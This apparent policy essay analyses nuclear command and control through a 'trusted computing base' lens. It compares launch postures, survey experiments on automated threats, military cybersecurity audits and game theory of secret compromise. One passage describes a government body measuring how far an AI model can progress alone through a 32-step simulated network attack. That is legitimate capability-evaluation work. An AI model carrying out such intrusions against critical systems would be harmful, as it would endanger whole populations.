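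A third reply, from computer security, is to separate a system's inputs from its TCB. A sound TCB enforces the policy whatever users type. Launch orders already work this way, since crews who check codes properly do not need to trust the satellite that delivered the message. But the reply does not cover every input, because an input can safely be left outside the TCB only if something inside can recognise and reject a bad one. Warning satellites also supply inputs, and detection depends on them.

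This reply is the most useful because it focuses effort on what a government can control. A government cannot secure every newspaper and website, but it can require advisers to confirm a report through diplomats or intelligence before it influences a launch decision. If they reliably do so, the TCB includes the advisers but not the news. If a president reads an unconfirmed story on a phone during a missile warning, that story is part of the TCB for as long as the president believes it.

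The table combines the replies. It shows what else would have to fail for a component's misbehaviour to break a requirement, and omits components whose failures the state would discover and correct in time.

| Component | What else would have to fail | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Relay satellites | The other routes for orders | Inside for launch |
| Planning simulators | Exercises and staff checks, where these are possible | Inside for launch |
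| Suppliers of parts | Inspection, and any backup for the part | Inside for whatever the part serves |
| Warhead simulation codes | The warhead, or the non-nuclear tests | Inside for launch, if a response must include a working weapon |
| News | The advisers who check it, and usually a sensor | Outside if advisers reliably check it; otherwise inside for no false launch |
| Crews and technicians | A second person or a backup system | Inside for whatever they operate or maintain |
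| The president | Nothing, once a false warning has arrived | Inside for no false launch only |
| Voters and budget-setters | Does not apply, because commanders can see the result and adapt | Outside |

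## How the answer changes from one nuclear state to another

American rules put the president in the TCB. Another state could own the same satellites and missiles but depend on different people and machines. Much of the difference comes from posture, which is how a state plans to use its nuclear weapons and how ready it keeps them. Posture determines who can authorise a launch and how soon the forces must carry it out.

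### Firing before impact or after it

A state that launches on warning fires while the enemy's missiles are still in flight, before they can destroy its own. A state that rides out an attack waits until warheads have exploded and then retaliates with whatever has survived.

Suppose a state keeps all its missiles in silos that an enemy can destroy, and plans to launch on warning. If its satellites miss an attack, it may have no missiles left to fire, so the satellites belong to the TCB for launch as well as for detection. The satellites and radars also belong to the TCB for the no-false-launch requirement, because the leader may act on a false warning from them.

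A state that plans to ride out an attack before retaliating can survive both missed and false warnings. If it misses a warning, it loses some weapons but can still retaliate if enough survive. A false warning does no harm if leaders keep to the plan, because they wait for explosions and none come. The state depends instead on whatever must survive the attack, including the weapons, someone with authority to use them and a way to send the order. A state that plans to fire within twenty minutes may be able to rely on a transmitter in an ordinary building, but one that plans to fire the next day needs a transmitter that will survive the attack.

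Warning satellites keep some value even for a state that plans to wait before retaliating, because they help to show who attacked. Its leaders may also change their minds and launch when a warning arrives, unless their forces are physically unable to launch that quickly.

The United States can launch on warning or wait and retaliate after an attack. Its silo-based missiles may have to launch before incoming warheads hit, while its submarines can wait, so early-warning satellites matter much more to the silo-based missiles than to the submarines. Giving up launch on warning would not remove the satellites from the American trusted computing base entirely, since bombers and airborne command posts need notice to get away from their bases.

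Russia also has a warning system that can support a launch before impact. Like the American system, it relies on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, according to *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urges governments to move away from postures that call for prompt counterattack. This would limit the damage a sensor error could do, though it would not make any sensor more reliable.

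### China's move towards launch on warning

China long planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The Pentagon now believes China is building an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it fire before the first enemy warhead explodes. Its annual report on the Chinese military, published on 23 December 2025, gave details of the warning system for the first time, according to Korda. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground-based radars can probably confirm the alert later.

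If a missile takes just under half an hour to arrive, Chinese leaders would have about 25 minutes after the alert to wait for the radars, decide and launch. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave them less time.

The evidence about the weapons is less certain. The Pentagon judges that China has "likely loaded" more than 100 silos with missiles that are "very likely intended to support" the new posture, as Breaking Defense (2025) reports. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images of the silo fields to corroborate the loading, though he notes that the Pentagon may have other intelligence. In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The Heritage Foundation treats this as a sign that they can launch several silo-based missiles rapidly, as the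 posture requires. The exercise is weaker evidence about how leaders would decide to launch. The Pentagon says only that China "probably made progress" in 2024, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. These findings suggest that China is building the capability to fire on warning, but they do not establish that it has decided to do so.

If China adopts launch on warning, its satellites, radars and the software that combines their data will join the TCB for launching the silo-based missiles. They could then also cause a false launch, which they could hardly do while China planned to wait for an attack to land before retaliating.

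Suppliers will have less room for error too. The Pentagon links corruption in Chinese procurement to faults such as malfunctioning silo lids. Engineers might free a stuck lid in a day, but not in 25 minutes. The Pentagon also sees no Chinese interest in an agreement with the United States to notify each other of missile launches. Such notices matter because a state that launches on warning has little time to identify a rocket, as the 1995 alarm over a Norwegian research rocket showed.

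### British submarines

Britain depends far less on warning. It has four submarines armed with Trident missiles and has kept a missile submarine on patrol continuously since 1969. According to Gower (2019), in *UNITED KINGDOM*, the missiles on patrol are at several days' notice to fire and have not been targeted since 1994. Gower is a retired rear admiral who handled nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, and he limits his account to public information. At that notice, if a report of incoming missiles were false, Britain would find out before it could launch, because no missiles would arrive. The prime minister can shorten the notice in a crisis, which would remove some of this protection.

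In Britain, only the prime minister can order a nuclear strike, but the crew of HMS Vanguard keeps the launch key on board, according to The Japan Times (2025). Gower says no coded lock controlled from ashore enforces the prime minister's authority, and gives the "last resort" policy as the reason. The government declined to comment when a member of the House of Lords asked whether Trident would have such locks, according to Hansard (1995).

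Under that policy, each new prime minister writes a letter to each submarine's commander with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The commander may open it only after a long series of checks suggests that the government has been destroyed. A letter ordering retaliation would be useless if the crew still needed a code from London. Gower therefore infers that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch.

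The no-unauthorised-launch requirement therefore depends on the crew and its procedures. Two people handle a firing message at every stage after it leaves the prime minister. On board, two officers other than the commander authenticate the message and decode it with separate cryptographic sets. These checks protect an honest crew against a forged order, but they would not stop a large enough group of crew members who agreed to fire without any order. The smallest group that could break the requirement is thus entirely aboard the submarine, although public sources do not show how many people it would need. If the codes needed for launch were kept ashore, the group would also need someone there.

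The crew is also part of the TCB for launch. Robert Forsyth, a former officer on Britain's earlier Polaris submarines, wrote in a published reply to Gower that he and a fellow officer had agreed not to fire unless they had positive indications that Britain was under attack. Gower answered that this had left a "gaping hole" in British and NATO security. If Forsyth remembers correctly, the two officers might have refused a valid order to strike first, without anyone in London knowing of the risk. Gower reports that the communications system has never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than 50 years, but such tests cannot show whether officers would obey a real order.

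Gower also requires the communications to have no single point of failure, but the fleet itself may have one. If only one submarine is at sea and an enemy sinks it in a surprise attack that also destroys the others in port, the fleet cannot meet the requirement to be able to launch, however reliable its radio links are.

### Delegation and Perimeter

A letter of last resort deals with decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders before they can order retaliation. Another remedy is to delegate the authority to launch. British prime ministers can name deputies in a crisis, and before submarines took over the strategic role, a Royal Air Force commander could release the weapons in an extreme emergency. Each extra person with authority makes it harder to prevent a launch by killing leaders, but is also another person who could order one wrongly.

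If launch authority passes only under certain conditions, someone or something has to check whether they are met. In Britain, the submarine's commander does this. The Soviet Union gave part of the job to a machine called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes. Once someone had activated it, Perimeter monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors indicated one and Perimeter then found no working communications link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Some form of the system may still be active.

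The sensors and software in the Soviet Perimeter system helped determine who was allowed to fire missiles, though they did not fire them. In most command systems, a broken communications link can only stop an order. In Perimeter, a broken link was also one of the conditions for giving someone else launch authority. The link was therefore part of the trusted computing base (TCB) for preventing unauthorized launches ("never") as well as for ensuring that authorized launches could be carried out ("always").

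Whether a launch after a mistaken transfer of authority counts as authorised depends on the rules. It would be unauthorised if the official had authority only when the leaders were actually dead. If the official had authority whenever Perimeter transferred it, the launch would be authorised but would still violate the no-false-launch requirement. The sensors are in the TCB under either rule.

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation after an American first strike, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. It may also have made another mistake, launching on a false alarm, less likely, because a leader who expects retaliation even after his death has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

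### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea adopted a broader condition in a law of 8 September 2022. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear use, but if an attack by hostile forces places the command system "in danger", a strike is to follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). The law aims to deter a decapitation strike, which South Korea and the United States have simulated in exercises. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes Kim as having to balance making his arsenal more useful against keeping it within a highly personal system of rule.

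The clause in North Korea's law does not mention a computer, so "automatically" could mean that officers have standing orders, like the letter given to a British commander. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that delegating authority to lower commanders in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

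The clause's condition is easier to meet than Perimeter's, whether people or machines carry it out. A conventional missile aimed at a headquarters might be enough, even if there has been no nuclear explosion and Kim is still alive. The TCB therefore includes whatever officers use to learn that the command system is in danger, perhaps an air-defence radar or a telephone line.

The table shows what would have to go wrong for each arrangement to cause a nuclear launch when no nuclear attack has happened. The fully automated system is hypothetical.

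| Arrangement | What would have to go wrong |
|---|---|
| Launch on warning | The sensors report a false attack, and the leader believes them |
| British letter of last resort | Signals from Britain stop, the commander's checks fail to find the real reason, and the letter orders retaliation |
| Perimeter, once activated | The sensors report a false explosion, the link to the leadership fails, and the official decides to fire |
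| Perimeter without the official | The sensors report a false explosion, and the link fails |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Officers or machines conclude, rightly or wrongly, that a hostile attack has endangered the command system |

A longer list in the right-hand column does not always mean a safer arrangement, because the failures may share a cause. A large earthquake could disturb Perimeter's seismic sensors and cut its communications at the same time. It would not produce the radiation of a nuclear explosion, so the risk of a false alarm depends largely on whether all the kinds of sensor had to agree. Removing the official would leave no one in Petrov's position to doubt the sensors.

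### Would automation make threats more effective?

A state might automate its launch system to make its nuclear threats more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state could be suicidal, so the other side may not believe that a leader would do it. The consequences would not stop a computer from launching unless someone had programmed it to weigh them. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective.

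In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people still decide whether to fire. In the other, an artificial intelligence system will launch if Russian sensors detect NATO's response. Each member of the public read one version, chosen at random. Because few members of Parliament (MPs) took part, each read both, in random order. The table shows the effect of automation.

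| Sample | Believed chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Believed chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Up over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
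| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference, at about 39% for both versions | Support for defying it down about 9 points | No significant difference |

In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told people outright that either Putin or a computer, depending on the version, would make the final decision. They dropped that wording from the later studies because a real system might allow a human override. The change made the versions less distinct, which may be why they found no clear effect on willingness to defy the threat in the second study.

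The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because the MPs were more willing to back down from an automated threat but no more inclined to believe it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to justify to voters. The evidence that they were more willing to back down is also statistically borderline, with a p-value of about 0.02. A strict correction for testing three outcomes would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

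A threat gives people a reason to comply only if defiance is more dangerous than compliance. In the first study, automation raised people's estimate of the chance of nuclear use after defiance by about 12 points, but it raised their estimate of the chance of an accident without defiance by about 13. On those averages, complying with an automated threat reduced the perceived danger no more than complying with one from Putin. Yet automation made people more willing to comply, perhaps because the situation frightened them more. This fits poorly with Lindsay's condition that punishment should come only when an adversary crosses a red line.

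All three studies also gave automation a large advantage by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) acknowledges that a real adversary would find this extremely hard to verify. A state would not share its source code, for fear of revealing a weakness, and could gain from bluffing. The article calls the effects "meaningful but modest". Survey answers may also differ from decisions in a real crisis, and the scenario concerned a threat to protect a conquest, not one to deter a nuclear first strike.

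The experiments therefore give leaders some reason to claim that they have automated their forces, but a weaker reason to do it. A bluff might bring much of the benefit without adding any sensors to the part of the system that authorises a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to refuse to give up so much control. They think the temptation to automate would be greatest for a state that fears decapitation or is losing a conventional war. Forces that can survive a first strike would reduce the temptation for a state worried about its own survival, but not for one that wants to use the threat to take territory.

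## How open these systems are to compromise

A list of what a state depends on does not show how easily an adversary could compromise each item. US auditors have examined the security of many military computer systems, but most of their published work concerns systems other than nuclear command.

### Tests of new weapon systems

The most detailed public evidence is several years old. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed reports of security tests the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on selected weapon systems under development. Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing in those years had "mission-critical" vulnerabilities, flaws that could stop a system from doing its job. Two testers got into one system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Most test teams needed only fairly simple tools.

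Operators were often slow to notice the testers. One team worked for several weeks without being detected. When another team brily put a system out of action, its operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal. On a third system, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but it was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. Programmes also did not always fix known flaws. One had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities that an earlier assessment had identified.

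It is unclear how much of this applies to nuclear command. GAO did not name the systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether any belonged to NC3. The systems were also unfinished, and engineers may have fixed some flaws before the forces received them. Some programme officials objected that the testers had more information than a real attacker would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency dismissed this, because real attackers have far more time and money. The tests probably missed many flaws. One team had just 41 hours with a system, whereas Pentagon officials said a determined adversary could spend months or years on it. The tests also did not cover counterfeit parts, and in one case the testers were not allowed to attack the contractor's network, which the weapon used.

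The Pentagon has made progress since then. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reported that selected programmes had done or planned more security testing during development than earlier ones. But the Pentagon had awarded some contracts with no cybersecurity requirements and added only vague ones later, and a contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies.

### Audits of the warhead agency

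The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains American warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) assessed how well the agency followed six basic practices for managing cyber risk, such as assigning responsibilities and monitoring risks continuously. How well it followed them differed across three kinds of computer system.

| Kind of system | Examples | NNSA's progress on the six practices in 2022 |
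|---|---|---|
| Traditional IT | Computers used to design weapons | Four fully in place, two partly |
| Operational technology | Manufacturing equipment, building controls | None fully in place |
| Nuclear weapons IT | Computers inside weapons or in contact with them | Most in place or under way, but no strategy for threats specific to weapons |

Supervision of suppliers was also weak. Three of the seven contractors that run NNSA's sites did not believe their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity.

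GAO now lists all nine of its recommendations from that review as implemented. Most of the evidence it cites is new directives, strategies and budget plans, which are necessary but do not show that anyone has checked the machines. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) found that work on individual systems was still at an early stage. NNSA had no full inventory of its operational technology, which it estimated might include hundreds of thousands of items, and each of its sites was assessing a single system or component as a learning exercise. GAO's online overview of nuclear modernisation still describes this work as in its early stages, but the wording closely follows the 2023 report and may be out of date.

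The missing inventory makes it hard to define a TCB, because an engineer cannot apply the exclusion rule to an unlisted machine.

### Audits of nuclear command

On 12 January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General announced its *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026). It does not appear to have published any findings by early October. The audit's stated objective is to assess how effectively the department has reduced cybersecurity risks in "high-risk" NC3 systems. The auditors could do this by reviewing the department's remedies, without trying to break into any systems. The office did not define "high-risk", which could mean that a system is easy to attack or that losing it would be disastrous.

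The findings may stay secret even when the audit is finished. In June 2025 the same office completed its *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025), an assessment of whether the system would work after a nuclear attack. The report is classified, and the office has released no redacted version.

Under 10 U.S.C. § 499, military commanders must assess whether the nuclear command and control system could operate through a cyber attack by Russia, China or any other country they consider a threat. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has sponsored classified assessments of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and it reported further work on nuclear command in 2019 and 2020.

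The quality of such tests depends on the testers. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for 2019 warned of a widening gap between the abilities of the Pentagon's mock attackers and those of hostile states. Three years later, DOT&E wrote that shortages of staff and money still limited its ability to imitate such states. Both warnings concern military testing in general, but if they also apply to nuclear command, even a test that found no flaws would be weak evidence of security.

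### Why compromise is hard

Many senior military leaders consider the cyber threat to today's NC3 "fairly minimal", according to Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*. The main reason is that much of the system consists of dedicated point-to-point lines, with few links to the rest of the military or to civilian networks. Lin gives this layout more weight than the age of the equipment, which people often credit, because engineers have plugged even newly modernised parts into the old hardwired lines. Age does seem to protect the warheads. NNSA officials told GAO in 2023 that current weapons generally contain little at-risk information technology because they rely on older technology.

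Lindsay writes that the operational problems of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated". Almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering for its target. An attack on nuclear command would also take long reconnaissance, expert knowledge of the particular system, and rehearsals to assure commanders that it would work. The attackers would have to predict how the other side would respond when its equipment malfunctioned, and would need a way to monitor their own software. Lindsay compares such an attack to Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Stuxnet took years of preparation, and he expects a working nuclear deterrent to be a harder target than an enrichment plant.

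Even a successful intrusion may not last. Lindsay notes that systems change during a war as they are damaged and as their owners switch to reserve modes. An attacker could spend years learning a network and then find that it works differently in wartime.

Redundancy adds to the work of an attacker who wants to block a launch order, but it gives less protection against a false warning.

Lindsay's judgement covers only control that is both remote and covert. An outsider would need roughly that kind of control to cause an unauthorised launch, because the system would have to do something specific before anyone intervened. Detection and launch can fail more simply, because it is enough that a system sends no signal at the right moment. Neither an insider nor a supplier who delivers a faulty part needs remote access.

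Secrecy is a weaker protection than isolation because a state may not know when its secrets have leaked. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme to disrupt Soviet command of nuclear and conventional forces. It was one of the United States' most sensitive secrets, but Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage. The programme also shows that a nuclear power has seriously planned this kind of attack.

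American commanders have not always been so confident either. In 2013 the head of STRATCOM said he was "very concerned" about a cyber attack on nuclear command and on the weapons themselves.

### What modernisation changes

Isolation will protect the system less if the Pentagon connects it to more networks. The Pentagon is already replacing many elements of NC3. Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2014 that the command was working to replace hardwired point-to-point links with a network based on internet protocols. Werner Dahm, who chaired the Air Force's scientific advisory board, expected new nuclear delivery systems to have some connection to the rest of the fighting forces. GAO reported in 2023 that the newer warhead designs due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more information technology.

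The Pentagon can't avoid this by keeping the old equipment indefinitely. General Hyten, a later head of STRATCOM, called NC3 resilient and reliable in March 2019 but said that its functionality would be in question in about ten years. A new system also lets engineers build in protections that the old one lacks, such as better message authentication. Lin nevertheless expects several parts of the modernisation programme to increase cyber risk, and he thinks officials may have to give up some new capabilities to limit it.

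Peripheral systems already have more connections than the core. In 2018 GAO noted that logistics and personnel systems sometimes share networks with weapons, and that some weapons depend on electrical systems that may connect to the public internet. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force Defense Critical* (2026) examined the infrastructure that supports important Air Force missions. According to MeriTalk's *DOD IG Says Air Force Improved Cybersecurity at Critical Sites, but Gaps*, the Air Force had made progress, but all five bases in the audit lacked staff with enough cyber expertise, and some known vulnerabilities remained unfixed. Auditors also found that nobody had told most control system owners about flaws they could have fixed.

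The public version of the audit omits technical details, so it does not show whether any of these flaws could affect a nuclear mission. But a base's power and cooling can matter to nuclear command, as STRATCOM's trouble with its chillers showed. The audit therefore partly supports Avin and Amadae's view that the periphery is less protected than the core, although nobody has published a comparable audit of the core.

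In *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, Matteucci (2021) advised the United States to assume that adversaries will compromise parts of NC3. She argued that attackers can hide who they are, so threats of retaliation will not reliably stop them. If money is too short to protect everything, she would concentrate it on a "thin line" of the most vital subsystems. She would also appoint a chief engineer to oversee the whole architecture, and keep dedicated teams of mock attackers in their posts long enough to become expert. She wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, and drew on visits to STRATCOM and about 25 earlier interviews.

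Her assumption is a planning rule, not a finding that anyone has broken in. If designers assume that an adversary will compromise any one component, no requirement may have a cut set with only one member. If they assume two, every cut set needs at least three members. Some requirements could not pass even the first test, because a president who believes a false warning can order a launch alone.

### The cost of an attack

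Avin and Amadae treat security as a matter of cost, so their argument about compromise does not depend on any particular flaw. Defenders can rarely make an attack impossible, but a system is "effectively secure" if they can make an attack cost more than an attacker is willing to pay. If automation makes the attack cheaper, the system can become insecure without anyone having changed it. An accurate audit could therefore become misleading within a few years.

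How much automation lowers the cost of an attack depends on what the attacker is paying for. In this example, which uses invented numbers, automation cuts the cost of skilled labour by 90 per cent but does not change the other costs, which include spying, physical access and rehearsal.

| Target | Labour | Other costs | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office network | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
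| Isolated command system | 40 | 60 | 100 | 64 |

On these assumptions, cheap automation endangers peripheral systems first. It cuts the cost of attacking the office network by 72 per cent and the cost of attacking the command system by 36 per cent. An attacker willing to spend 5 can now afford to attack the office network. Attacking the command system is still too expensive for almost everyone, though an attacker with a budget of 70 can now afford it.

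The effort needed to defeat a whole requirement is the total effort of compromising every member of its easiest cut set. Identical backups add little to this total, because most of the work on the first also applies to the second. Lindsay therefore recommends using different kinds of system, but warns that they are harder to fit together. Adapting an attack from one system to another is largely skilled labour, so automating that labour may reduce the benefit of using different systems.

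Lower costs could also change who attacks. Lindsay expects attempts on nuclear command to come mainly from other nuclear powers, partly because few others have the skill and partly because an attacker would want nuclear forces of its own in case the operation failed. Automation could give more actors the skill, but not the nuclear forces.

Defenders can also use automation to find flaws before an enemy does, but this helps only if they then fix the flaws. One programme repaired only one of the 20 flaws it already knew about.

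In 2021, Matteucci mentioned cyber attacks aided by artificial intelligence as something that could quickly worsen the threat to NC3. One way to measure this is to test how far an AI model can get through a long attack on its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Small improvements in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack. Suppose that any failed step ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time would complete all 32 in about 3 per cent of attempts, and would need 29 attempts on average for one success. At 99 per cent per step, it would complete 72 per cent of attempts and need only 1.4 on average.

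A simulated network is very different from a nuclear command system. The testers know that a route through the simulation exists because they built it, and a model can fail repeatedly with little consequence. A failed attempt on a real command system might alert its owners, who could close the route and look for others, so an attacker would care more about the chance of succeeding on the first try than about the average price. The attacker would also have to reach an isolated network, learn unfamiliar equipment without a copy to practise on, and stay hidden until a crisis. A high score in the simulation is therefore good evidence that labour is getting cheaper, but much weaker evidence about the other costs, which probably make up most of the price of attacking the core.

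### Judging a classified system

Outsiders have to judge NC3 by public evidence about similar systems. If it is like the weapon systems the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017, it probably has serious flaws. Those tests are weak evidence of whether an attacker could reach the flaws, however, if NC3 is unusually isolated. It may have many errors that nobody outside can exploit. Its security would then depend heavily on staying isolated, and every new connection would need as much scrutiny as the equipment behind it.

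Outsiders cannot infer an audit's verdict from the fact that its results are secret. The inspector general would have good reason to classify any report on nuclear command, favourable or damning, because either would help an adversary decide where to look. Official statements of confidence are also hard for outsiders to check. The people who make them have access to the evidence, but programme officials also told GAO that their systems were secure, even though some of those systems had never had a security assessment.

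The public record shows that military computers can't be assumed safe just because they are military, and it justifies independent testing of the most important components. It does not support a numerical estimate of how likely an adversary is to compromise NC3. That would require at least the wiring, the test results and the record of past intrusions, and the government publishes none of these in useful detail.

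## Why a compromise undermines deterrence

Deterrence works through an adversary's beliefs, so hacking a radio link doesn't weaken it unless someone learns of the intrusion or something goes wrong because of it. Avin and Amadae cover the connection between compromise and deterrence in a few sentences. Spelled out, their argument runs as follows:

1. Deterrence holds if the adversary believes that retaliation will follow an attack, and only an attack.
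2. That belief depends on the TCB, which has to detect the attack, carry the order and prevent any other launch.
3. An intruder can compromise part of the TCB in secret.
4. The owner often cannot tell whether its systems would still work.
5. Therefore a compromise costs the owner either its credibility or its restraint.

The claims about secrecy and the owner's ignorance are plausible. One Pentagon test team worked inside a weapon system for several weeks without anyone noticing, and no state can rehearse a nuclear war from end to end.

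Deterrence depends on what the adversary thinks of the trusted computing base (TCB), and the adversary may be wrong. It can be deterred by a broken launch network if it thinks the network works, and it won't be deterred by a sound one that it is convinced is broken. The weak point in the argument is therefore the claim that the adversary's belief depends on the TCB itself. The argument must also show how a compromise changes somebody's mind, or how it does damage without changing anyone's.

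### A first strike in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker gains 5 from a nuclear first strike and loses 100 if the defender retaliates. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at *p*, it expects the strike to be worth 5 − 100*p*. This value is positive only when *p* is below 5 per cent, so the defender can deter the attacker with a rather unreliable arsenal.

This assumes that an attacker who holds back is safe. If there is a chance *a* that it will suffer a nuclear attack anyway, holding back is worth −100*a*, and attacking pays when

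5 − 100*p* > −100*a*, or *p* − *a* < 0.05.

Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the attacker's chance of being hit if it attacks and its chance of being hit if it doesn't. This is why the words "and only an attack" matter. A compromise can reduce the difference by making retaliation less likely or an unprovoked launch more likely.

| Situation | Attacker's estimate of being hit if it attacks | Its estimate of being hit if it holds back | Does attacking pay? |
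|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's systems work, calm period | 95% | 0% | No |
| Attacker trusts a secret exploit, calm period | 3% | 0% | Yes |
| Exploit only partly effective, calm period | 40% | 0% | No |
| Exploit only partly effective, severe crisis | 40% | 38% | Yes |

In the second row, the attacker has found a way to disable the defender's command system and has lowered its estimate of the chance of retaliation to 3 per cent. It now expects a first strike to be worth +2. The defender does not know this and still puts the chance of retaliation at 95 per cent, so it believes the attacker faces a loss of 90 and sees little danger in refusing every demand.

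The attacker can misjudge the crisis too. To estimate the chance of retaliation at 3 per cent, it must be about 97 per cent sure that the exploit will work. If the exploit's true chance of working is 90 per cent, the chance of retaliation is 9.5 per cent and the strike is worth −4.5. The attacker might also mistake the defender's firmness for a bluff, because firmness looks strange in a state with a disabled arsenal, even though the defender sincerely believes in its own threat.

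A bargain would suit both sides. The attacker would rather have a concession worth 3 than a strike worth 2, and the defender would surely make a small concession to avoid a nuclear attack. But a defender who believes the attacker would lose 90 by striking has no reason to offer anything.

### Why the attacker keeps its advantage secret

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* why the attacker won't remedy this by revealing what it can do. If it proves that it can disable the command system, the defender can repair the flaw, and the chance of retaliation returns to 95 per cent. If it only hints, it sounds like a bluffing state. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem because the attacker would need the defender to promise not to use the information, and no such promise would be believable.

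A state can show off its nuclear weapons because an enemy who knows how many missiles it has can still do little to stop them all. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph their bases. Most other weapons lose some of their value when the enemy learns about them, and cyber weapons can lose nearly all of it. Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are more useful for winning a war than for deterring one.

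This argument draws on a theory of war as failed bargaining. Two states that agree on how a war would turn out can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Openly displayed arsenals help them agree. A secret exploit leaves them with different estimates of their relative strength, and neither can correct the other's.

The outcome depends on whether the owner finds the compromise and can repair it. The table summarizes Gartzke and Lindsay's predictions for a crisis in which each side tries to make the other back down.

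| What the owner knows | No real compromise | Real compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Has found nothing | Deterrence holds | Higher risk of war, because both sides stand firm |
| Has found something it cannot repair | The adversary can bluff, or the owner may strike before it loses its weapons | The adversary can extract concessions, or the owner may strike before it loses its weapons |
| Has found and repaired something | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

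"No real compromise" includes false alarms from the owner's security software. The middle row shows that the commitment problem isn't absolute, since an attacker can reveal an exploit that takes months to remove. But any concession the attacker wins may be temporary, because the owner can back out once its systems work again.

Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is better able to break into the other's networks, and the weak state is less likely to notice. The strong state also wants the exploit as insurance in case deterrence fails, but having it makes failure more likely. They expect less danger between the United States and Russia, whose networks are harder to penetrate and whose arsenals are much larger. Even so, they describe the increase in the risk of nuclear war as slight.

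Lindsay later listed 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. He attributes only one, the commitment problem, to rational calculation without further assumptions. Two others might be rational in special circumstances, three involve a malfunction or an unauthorised act, and the rest depend on error, panic or confusion. He considers the commitment problem the most dangerous because clear thinking in a crisis would not prevent it.

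*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, begins to formalize these ideas. It starts from the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to swerve but both do worst if neither does. In ordinary chicken, a player who is sure the other will drive straight should swerve, but after a secret compromise, each side has a reason to expect the other to swerve.

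### False confidence and fear

Avin and Amadae predict that a state unaware that its systems are compromised may be falsely confident and issue reckless threats, while one that suspects a compromise may feel more vulnerable than it is and attack first.

The defender in the example has false confidence that its arsenal works. None of its actions would be unwise if the arsenal did work.

Fear of being attacked is a weaker reason to strike first than it seems. Suppose the defender discovers the exploit, cannot repair it, and considers attacking before its weapons become useless. Its rival's command system still works, so the defender faces a 95 per cent chance of retaliation. With the same stakes as before, attacking first is worthwhile only if the defender puts its chance of being attacked above 90 per cent. The defender's vulnerability may raise that estimate, since the rival now has less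 to fear, but it does not reduce the rival's ability to retaliate.

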